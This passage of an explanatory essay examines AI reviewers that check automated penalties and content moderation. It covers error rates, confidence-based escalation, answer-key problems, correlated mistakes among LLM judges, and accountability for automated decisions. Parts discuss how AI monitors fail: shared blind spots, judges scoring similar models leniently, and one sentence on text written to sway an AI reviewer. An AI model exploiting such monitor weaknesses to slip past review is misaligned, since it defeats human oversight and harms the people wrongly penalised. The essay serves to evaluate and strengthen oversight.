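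The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have since replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests, and that the company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently performs better than the existing methods.

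The company reports that in such tests its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes and find 10% more violations. That would mean fewer wrongful removals and fewer missed violations, but relative figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. For example, if people wrongly removed 10 of every 100 posts they acted on, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7.

Some of the other claims don't include how often the system was wrong. Meta reports that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but not how many innocent messages it also stopped. Meta also reports that another system cut user reports of impersonated celebrities by 80%, but that is not an error rate. The most informative claim is that, for adult sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

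Meta also measures how often its enforcement is correct by having people label a sample of the content it acted on, as its *Precision* (2025) explains. Two people may look at the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct actions at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. For the third quarter of 2025, Social Media Today quotes the company's figures as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

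This is stronger evidence than a test before deployment, but it measures the whole system, including the human reviewers who remain. The improvement on Instagram may be due to the language models or to something else that changed in those months. The figures also cover posts, not account bans. An error rate of 8% or 9% is large at this scale. Some years ago, when Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, the Oversight Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily.

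Meta employees give a much less favourable account. They told the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some of the teams that could correct it have shrunk by half. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board is more hopeful about coverage of neglected languages, but it also finds that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and calls for more data on how the systems perform. Meta's averages and its employees' complaints could both be accurate, since an average can improve while some groups of users fare worse.

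Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal is often more AI. Both might be true if few appeals reach a person for a final decision.

Banks have a similar problem with software that flags suspicious transactions, because somebody has to review every alert and many are harmless. An AI reviewer that can only close alerts works in the customer's favour, and its mistakes let money launderers go unnoticed for longer. If the bank also lets it confirm alerts and freezes accounts as a result, its mistakes can lock innocent customers out of their accounts. A vendor may advertise how many alerts its product clears, but that figure measures the labour saved, not how often the product makes either kind of mistake.

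### Seven reviewers instead of a hundred

None of these figures gives the two rates an agency would need to judge an AI reviewer of automated penalties: the share of wrong penalties it catches and the share of correct ones it flags by mistake. Invented rates can still show how the two affect the results. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million proposed penalties with 50,000 wrong, the AI reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 3% of the correct ones.

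The AI reviewer escalates 68,500 penalties to people, of which 40,000 are wrong and 28,500 are correct. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 11,400 hours, which would occupy about seven human reviewers instead of the 100 needed to read all one million penalties. The other 931,500 take effect without a person seeing them, and 10,000 of those are wrong.

This is a strong result for AI review. Seven people who read 68,500 files chosen at random would come across about 3,400 wrong penalties. When the AI reviewer chooses the files, they see nearly twelve times as many and spend about 17 minutes per error instead of three hours and twenty minutes. More than half of the files they read contain a mistake, so they have good reason to stay alert.

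The seven human reviewers still have to recognise the mistakes. If they correctly refuse nine in ten of the 40,000 flagged wrongful penalties, another 4,000 go through, making 14,000 altogether. Automation bias could also lead them to cancel correct penalties because the AI reviewer flagged them. If an agency blocked every flagged case without human review, all 28,500 offenders whose penalties were correctly imposed but flagged would escape them.

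A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of this. The AI reviewer in the example gives the right verdict in 96.2% of cases, but a program that approved every penalty without reading it would be right in 95%.

The result changes a good deal with the two rates:

| Wrong penalties caught | Correct penalties flagged | Cases escalated | Human reviewers needed | Wrongful passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
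| 80% | 3% | 68,500 | about 7 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 10% | 135,000 | about 14 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 3% | 48,500 | about 5 | 30,000 |
| 28% | 3% | 42,500 | about 4 | 36,000 |

A low staffing cost can be misleading, because an AI reviewer that misses more errors escalates fewer cases. The 28% in the last row is the share of errors a reviewer would catch if the other 72% came from something like Michigan's averaged wages and it caught all the rest. It would let through the same 36,000 wrongful penalties as the officials who had twenty seconds per file. To do better, it would have to compare files or obtain the weekly wages.

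### Which cases reach a person

The calculation assumes that the AI reviewer escalates the right cases. Many systems would do this by sending a case to a person whenever a confidence score falls below a threshold. Yorke tested such a rule on the parliamentary questions, using eight set-ups of the same model. The set-ups differed in ways a developer might consider minor, such as whether the instructions included worked examples or asked the model to reason before answering. Their accuracy, measured against the topics chosen by human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

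A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Yorke scored each answer by the probability of the most likely topic code at a chosen point in the output, and flagged answers that scored below 0.99 for human review. Under the same rule, the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up.

The standard set-up flagged 36.0% of the answers. Accuracy was 83.6% among the rest, compared with 69.6% overall. These percentages imply that people would have seen about two thirds of the answers that differed from the human coding and nearly a quarter of those that matched it. The set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning flagged only 0.9% of the answers, and accuracy was 68.7% among the rest, compared with 68.5% overall. People would have seen about six of the nearly 380 answers that differed from the human coding.

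The timing of the score may explain the result. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the program may read the score before the model gives its final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. Yorke cautions that the result concerns this particular procedure and does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. No people reviewed the flagged answers, and newer models may behave differently.

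Even so, the finding matters for any agency that plans to review by exception. If the same spread applied to a million penalties, people would see either 9,000 cases or 410,000, enough work for about one reviewer or about 41. Either way, the agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain decision. To find out whether the rule works, it would need to randomly audit the cases that the AI reviewer did not escalate.

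### What counts as the correct answer

Counting an AI reviewer's errors requires correct answers to compare its findings with. Agencies could use their large stores of past decisions, but officials often disagree. Engstrom and Ho report that in one region, one Social Security judge granted benefits in 8% of cases and another in 98%. Offices assign cases to their judges at random, and award rates varied far more than chance could explain. If past decisions were the standard, whether an AI reviewer counted as right about a claimant would depend partly on which judge had heard the case.

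Scoring an AI reviewer against past human decisions also favors one that repeats human mistakes. Suppose officials decided 90 of 100 old cases correctly. An AI reviewer that got all 100 right would score 90%, while one that reproduced every human mistake would score 100%. Comparing the AI with the best available experts, as Meta does, reduces the problem, but the experts' errors still count as correct answers.

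Appeal outcomes seem more reliable because someone has examined those cases twice, but they leave out errors that nobody appealed. Meta's language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud cases went to appeal. If 7% of the 50,000 people with wrongful penalties appealed and won, the records would show 3,500 errors and treat the other 46,500 as correct decisions. An AI reviewer that caught 40,000 of the errors would be credited with at most 3,500, and the rest would count as false alarms. A classifier trained on the same records would learn to recognise errors that affect the kind of people who appeal.

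Some cases have no single correct answer. One question in Yorke's sample concerned a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the set-ups filed it under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose social welfare. Yorke thinks both readings capture part of the question. On 191 other questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one, which does not establish who was right. Discretionary decisions are even harder to check, because two officials can look at the same driver's circumstances and reasonably disagree about whether to fine her.

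The official measure of success may also leave out wrongful rejections. Under a 2025 federal law, Michigan must pay a share of food assistance costs that depends on its payment error rate. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error, Michigan Advance notes, citing the Brookings Institution. If the state judged its case reader by that rate, the tool could get a perfect score even if it missed every family that staff had wrongly turned away.

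Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies set aside a random selection of cases for people to decide without the algorithm, and compare the results. This deals with the bias in appeals, because random selection includes people who would never have objected. It also prevents the algorithm's recommendations from influencing their decisions. But if a single judge decided each case, the comparison would still depend on whether that judge was closer to the 8% or the 98%. Several people would have to decide each case separately, with enough time to contact the claimant.

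## Do several AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

The AI reviewer in the earlier example missed 20% of the 50,000 wrong penalties, so 10,000 took effect without a person seeing them. An agency could add a second AI reviewer to look for those 10,000. It would catch none of them if it missed exactly the same cases as the first, and all of them if it missed entirely different ones.

### What a second reviewer adds

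Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 when a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when the two always miss the same cases. If each reviewer misses a share p of the wrong penalties, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. With p = 0.2, it is 4% of the wrong penalties, or 2,000. The second term is the extra overlap from correlated errors. At ρ = 0.25, it adds another 4%, so 4,000 wrong penalties pass both reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, 6,000 do.

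These figures assume that either reviewer can stop a penalty and send it to a person. That also gives every correct penalty two chances of a false alarm. If each reviewer flags 3% of the 950,000 correct penalties, and their false alarms are as correlated as their misses, the results are as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Wrong penalties that both miss | Correct penalties that at least one flags | People needed to read flagged cases |
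|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 56,100 | about 11 |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 49,200 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 42,300 | about 9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 28,500 | about 7 |

Even at ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer finds 4,000 more wrong penalties and requires about two more staff. People spend about 45 minutes reading for each additional error found, whatever the correlation, because a higher correlation reduces new catches and new false alarms in the same proportion. That is more time per error than with one AI reviewer, but far less than when people read everything. If the agency blocked the penalty in every flagged case without human review, adding the second reviewer would let another 13,800 offenders escape.

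Requiring both reviewers to object has the opposite effect. At ρ = 0.25, they would jointly flag only about 7,800 correct penalties, but 16,000 wrong ones would pass.

Designers sometimes rely on AI models making independent errors. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents that pairs two different kinds of model and sends their disagreements to people. The models are wrong on about 8.7% and 4.4% of the fields, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on fewer than 0.4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong on about 1.8%, more than four times as many.

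### How many opinions is a panel worth?

An agency could also ask a whole panel. A formula from survey statistics converts n reviewers with correlated errors into the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would be equally reliable:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.25, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 3.1. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is four here, however many reviewers the agency adds.

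In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five models would have provided 90% of that.

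A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with independent errors. An agency that defended a penalty by saying that nine AI systems had approved it would be greatly overstating its evidence.

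Adding more models makes little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used similar tasks and found that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. The same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, and a measure of how varied the models' deviations were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The first range is the most relevant to a decision to pass or block a penalty.

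A panel of AI reviewers can outperform a single reviewer even when its members make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges of online shopping data were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, tested a majority vote of three language models at Pinterest. The majority vote found more violations and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model.

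None of the studies in this section tested AI reviewers on real enforcement decisions. The Pinterest result comes closest, because the models applied the platform's own rules to its own content. But Pinterest uses these labels only to estimate how much prohibited material people see, not to take action against anyone.

### How alike are the mistakes?

Software engineers ran into this problem forty years ago. Some safety-critical systems ran several programs written by separate teams and followed the majority, on the theory that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed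 together on 1,255 cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. Later analysis showed that even unrelated mistakes could cause failures on the same cases, because some inputs were harder to handle.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

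Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing those of similar ability from different developers and adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Despite this trend, better reviewers can still let through fewer wrong penalties. Suppose that better models halve the miss rate in the example from 20% to 10%, while the correlation doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Two reviewers would then let through 2,750 wrong penalties instead of 4,000. But a third or fourth opinion would add less than before, and the remaining errors would be harder to find by looking for cases where the reviewers disagree.

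In such studies, models may appear to make the same mistakes when they are right and the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for rough numerical estimates by small models. Removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

#### Accepting the same false claim

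Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is closer to a wrongful pass. They gave 15 open models true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from its output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two models can reach the same wrong output by different internal routes, so probes might have revealed differences not visible in the outputs.

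When outputs and probes were set to accept claims equally often, pairs of outputs both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because each was more accurate, even though their errors were slightly more correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the outputs).

These studies measure correlation in different ways, so their figures can't be used interchangeably. In Kim and colleagues' study, models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often both were wrong. When the only options are pass and block, two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer. Goel and colleagues' score also takes agreement on right answers into account. Kohli's correlation mixes different kinds of error, whereas the formula for two reviewers needs the correlation among wrong penalties alone.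 Gorbett and colleagues' figures fit the formula best because they cover only false claims. They make 0.25 a reasonable starting guess for two general-purpose models, although a benefit file is very different from a one-sentence claim.

Shared errors also matter across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a different language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of them may have been unsuitable. But if several agencies used similar AI reviewers, a person wronged by one agency might well be wronged by others too.

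### Similar training

The most obvious remedy is a second model that differs from the first. Running the same model again with new instructions adds little. In the shopping study, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. Retraining a model from a different random starting point doesn't remove the overlap either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in this way, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

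Choosing a second reviewer from another model family may still do little to reduce shared mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, with one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, that share rose slightly.

The example of a million penalties helps explain why. With two reviewers that each miss 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the wrongful passes from 4,880 to 4,080. But if the reviewer brought in to lower the correlation misses 25%, the number rises to about 4,750, which removes nearly all of the gain.

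Models that work in different ways can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only the probability of each permitted answer. All of them graded work such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. Where Jev made its 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

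Many of these grades were debatable because the human graders had often disagreed. The finding still matters for review by exception. In a common design, a cheap classifier settles the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this design. It often saved money, but when the fallback was one of the three original language models, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. The shared errors were most frequent in the cases that the classifier would have settled alone.

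Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models in small panels with weaker but less similar ones, which raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found across ten benchmarks that models that differed more in how they produced answers were slightly less likely to give the same wrong answer (correlations of about −0.10 to −0.14).

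An agency would learn more from testing the pair of models it would use on its own cases than from comparing brand names. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset.

They also devised a partial test for shared mistakes that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An agency could ask two AI reviewers whether the file shows that a claimant was abroad on 1 June, and separately whether it shows that she was in the UK that day. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. The test can't detect the mistake if both reviewers consistently place her in the wrong country.

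### Leniency towards similar models

An AI reviewer may also be too generous to the system it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

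An AI reviewer with no answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it approves the mistakes it would have made, even if it has no loyalty to the system it reviews. The problem is most serious when one language model proposes a penalty and a similar one reviews it. It matters less when the penalty comes from a camera classifier or fixed rules, which don't write persuasive explanations.

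A reviewer from another company should reduce this leniency, though Goel and colleagues found it across companies too. The agency can also have the reviewer decide from the file without seeing the first system's verdict or reasons, then compare the results. This prevents the first system's explanation from influencing the reviewer, but it won't catch a mistake that both systems would make from the file alone.

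*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) warns that a platform's second review may reject valid appeals if it shares the blind spots of the first. The platform would then see few successful appeals and could take this as a sign that its original decisions were accurate.

### The same faulty evidence

Two completely different models will make the same mistake if they both review a file that is wrong or incomplete in a way that misleads them. Michigan's averaged wages would have misled any reviewer that relied on them, and using different models would not have added the journeys home across the Irish border that were missing from HMRC's travel data.

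Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and AI models could recognise fake photographs of the kind used as evidence in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. They used 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. The four AI models accepted every real photograph, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from the image generator whose pictures were hardest to detect. The models also tended to be right or wrong about the same pictures, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84.

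The 136 human participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest generators. The correlation between their results and the models' was only 0.26 to 0.34. In this task, a person is therefore a more independent second reviewer than another model, but not a reliable one. Tan and colleagues propose combining trained people and AI screening with a record of each image's origin, created when the picture is taken. This record helps because it doesn't depend on how convincing the image looks.

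People under investigation may also write text designed to sway an AI reviewer, and similar reviewers could fall for the same trick.

### The same misreading of the rule

Reviewers can agree on the facts and still apply the wrong law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

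A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. An agency could avoid this by letting any one of its reviewers stop a penalty. But if 15 reviewers each independently flagged 3% of the correct penalties, together they would stop 37% of them.

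Some of the hardest questions depended on documents that the models did not have. Two concerned the same government resolution. No model answered the first correctly, and only one model answered the second correctly. Another question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and the researchers had deliberately given the models no internet access. Supplying the text of the rule and keeping it up to date may be enough to fix such errors, and could help more than adding a sixteenth model.

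Supplying the text won't help if the text is incomplete. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect this explains some of the shared errors in their study. In one set of learner essays, human graders gave 36.3% of their marks at the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models gave almost no marks that high. The human graders may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The researchers call this explanation exploratory, and Perplexity's Decider, which was given the same criteria, graded those essays about as accurately as the humans.

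In enforcement, the mistake may be in the instructions an agency gives every reviewer, as when Australian software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments after the law had changed. Two models that follow an outdated instruction will both approve the resulting decisions. Someone has to compare the instruction with the law, and a lawyer who does this carefully once could correct thousands of decisions.

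### Separate records

Accountants have long dealt with shared errors by separating duties. In a typical company, one employee orders goods, another records what arrives, and a third compares the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice before paying. An employee who wants to pay for goods that never arrived would have to deceive or recruit someone else.

The records matter as much as the number of people. If all three employees worked from the invoice, three signatures would prove only that the invoice existed. The warehouse record is useful because someone made it by counting boxes. For a similar reason, auditors ask a bank directly for a company's balance instead of relying on the company's copy of the statement.

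An enforcement agency should therefore ask where each reviewer's information comes from as well as who built the model. HMRC's payroll check used separate evidence, because an employer's report of wages doesn't depend on airline data. An AI reviewer with access to the payroll records could make the same check, so separate evidence doesn't always require a person. But the second record has to come from a separate source, because a match between two databases doesn't confirm an address if one copied it from the other.

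People are harder to replace when the missing fact is not in any database. A neighbour may know that the family never moved, and a local official may know that everyone in town flies from the airport across the border. An AI system can send the claimant a question, but it can only ask the right one if it has some idea of what might be wrong.

### Human reviewers share errors too

Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that human officials aren't independent of one another either. People in one agency attend the same training, follow the same manual and work towards the same targets. In Michigan, the staff used the same decision trees as the computer. A second official who reads the same file and follows the same manual adds no new evidence.

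In the available comparison, people's errors are still less correlated than models'. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, whereas nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. By the same formula, these figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models. But the estimate is based on answers drawn at random from a large pool, with the people treated as interchangeable, so it can't reflect habits that particular colleagues share. The same pool of people decided which answers were correct. Officials who all follow one manual would probably make more similar errors than the people in this pool.

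A more independent reviewer is also not necessarily a better one. Suppose the correlations from the photograph study, about 0.75 between two AI reviewers and 0.3 between an AI reviewer and a person, applied to the million penalties. A second AI reviewer that misses 20% of all wrong penalties would leave in place 8,000 of the 10,000 that the first one wrongly passed. A careful official with the same miss rate would leave 4,400. But an official so rushed that they miss half of all wrong penalties would leave 8,000, the same as the second AI reviewer.

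## Who answers for a decision that only AI has checked, and who can make an exception?

A rushed official and a second AI reviewer can each leave the same 8,000 wrongful penalties in place, but the people penalized may still care who checked their cases. One person may want to know why her penalty was upheld. Another may accept the facts but want leniency. Knowing the error rate doesn't help either of them find someone who can explain the decision or make an exception.

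### What being accountable requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent use as a general term for good government. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a single official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, an audit office or a parliament.

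Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, argues that an agency is accountable only if it may face consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. Other scholars think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough for accountability. For Bovens, the body that hears the agency's explanation may impose a punishment or block or change the decision, or an official's reputation may suffer. Consequences can also come from elsewhere. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. By this definition, publishing an AI reviewer's error rate doesn't make anyone accountable unless a particular body examines the figure and can do something about it.

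An AI reviewer does well on the first parts of this test. It can keep the file it read, the rule it applied and the score it gave for every case. An investigator can also rerun the file with one fact changed and see whether the verdict changes. An official who handled the case two years ago has probably forgotten it. The AI reviewer's written reasons are less dependable than these records, though officials' reasons can also be undependable.

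An AI reviewer has no salary, career or reputation to protect. Developers can still reduce its errors through training and testing, but someone needs a reason to do that work and to switch the reviewer off if it fails. Consequences therefore only have an effect if they fall on the person or organisation responsible for doing so.

The system that proposes penalties faces no consequences when the AI reviewer blocks one. This weakens an agency's case for calling the reviewer the forum to which that system is accountable, even though the reviewer examines the system's decisions, judges them and blocks some of them. If the reviewer stops 40,000 wrong penalties a year, someone still has to ask why the system keeps proposing them.

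Human sign-off doesn't automatically do better. An official who approves a penalty every six seconds can lose their job over a mistake, but can explain the decisions only by saying that the system recommended them.

### Blame without control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would cause some harms that no one could answer for. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. That seems fair when they can predict its behaviour, but they may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't resolve.

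The worst failures described so far don't fit this argument. Michigan's fraud system followed fixed rules, and anyone with access could trace the averaged wages to a consulting firm's recommendation and the agency's decision to adopt it. A trained AI reviewer fits the argument better, because nobody can say in advance which wrongful penalties it will pass. But an agency that has tested the reviewer knows roughly how many it will pass. If the agency uses it expecting 10,000 wrongful penalties to pass in a million cases, it has chosen that number, though not the people affected, and it is fair to ask the agency to defend that choice.

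The argument is harder to answer when the reviewer fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, because it may then be unfair to blame anyone. The agency can still explain what happened and compensate the people harmed, as employers do when an employee causes unforeseeable harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which too much blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators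 still received much of the blame.

Bulk approval puts officials in this position. Removing the signature requirement would be fairer to them, regardless of its effect on the error rate. But it might only shift the blame to someone else involved, such as the clerk who handles appeals or the contractor's engineer who last changed a threshold.

### When a computer's decision counts as an official's

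One way to close the gap is for the law to state whose decision it is. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Australian social security law is similar. The civil servant who heads the employment department, called the Secretary, can arrange for computer programs to make decisions that count as the Secretary's own, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies.

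These provisions prevent an agency from arguing that nobody made the decision, and they give the claimant someone to appeal against. They also place responsibility with people who have control over the system, since a department head can pay for better checks or shut it down. The arrangement has a precedent, as ministers have long answered for decisions by thousands of officials they have never met.

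When an official handles a case, a minister can usually find that person and ask what happened. If one program decided the case and another checked it, the decision is still legally the Secretary's, but no person has thought about it. The UK wording requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. That officer could explain how the system works, but might not be able to say why one family's circumstances weren't enough.

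A department head can explain a pattern of decisions to parliament, but a person who has lost a benefit usually wants to discuss one decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the template letter that Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, sent to some jobseekers when it cancelled their payments. The letter said only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, without explaining why the excuse had failed. It gave information about reviews in small print, and called itself a notice of a decision "under social security law" without explaining that this meant a tribunal could hear a challenge.

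People had judged those excuses and explained the outcome by telephone, but in one of four recordings that the Ombudsman's staff watched, the officer never mentioned the right to a review. Human involvement therefore doesn't guarantee a usable explanation, and an AI system could easily write a more specific letter than this template. But it can't supply an official with the authority to admit a mistake and reverse it. An agency that issues automated decisions in its name needs to give people a way to reach such an official.

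### Who checks the checker?

An agency that adds an AI reviewer because it doesn't fully trust the first system has the same reason to check the reviewer. It could add a third system, but it would have reason to check that one too.

Human institutions also face the problem that every checker needs checking. A supervisor checks the official, an auditor checks the supervisor, and parliament questions the auditor. All of them can make mistakes, but every agency has to stop adding checks at some point. The chain can reasonably end with someone who will suffer consequences if wrongful penalties go through, and who has information that didn't come from the checkers below.

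Oversight needs someone with both the authority and a strong reason to stop a faulty system, and that person needs information that doesn't come from the AI reviewer. A director who could lose her job over wrongful penalties has a reason to look for them, but if she sees only the AI reviewer's reports, she learns only what it detected. A researcher with an independent sample of cases may know how bad the system is but have neither the power nor a strong reason to stop it. A random audit can provide the independent information, provided that someone with authority has to act on the result.

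An AI system can supply some of that information if it has access to separate records. An agency could therefore use several layers of AI review without needing an endless series of reviewers, as long as the last layer reports to a person or body that faces consequences for mistakes. Those consequences also have to cover the right mistakes. The cost-sharing rule for Michigan's food assistance ignores wrongful rejections, so it gives the state no reason to look for them.

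The person who receives the penalty often knows the facts best and has the most at stake. A driver fined for holding a phone knows what was in her hand and has to pay the fine. But she can't reverse the decision herself, and many people in her position never complain.

### A discretion that nobody used

Australia unlawfully cancelled 985 unemployment payments even though an official had considered each case. The mistake concerned discretion, and two agencies' checks failed to catch it for more than two years.

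People who receive unemployment benefits in Australia must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, anyone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Those it considers capable enter a penalty zone, where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person must then reapply and go four weeks without it. The usual payment is about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

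Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties on people who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

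The procedure stayed the same. An officer at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded the failure in the computer system, which cancelled the payment at once. The procedure had no step for considering the second question, and officers didn't consider it. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 964 people had payments cancelled this way, some more than once.

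The 985 cancellations came to about 36 a month, so staff could have spent longer on each one. An extra hour per case would have taken 985 hours, or about 60% of one official's working year, spread over more than two years.

#### Why the checks missed it

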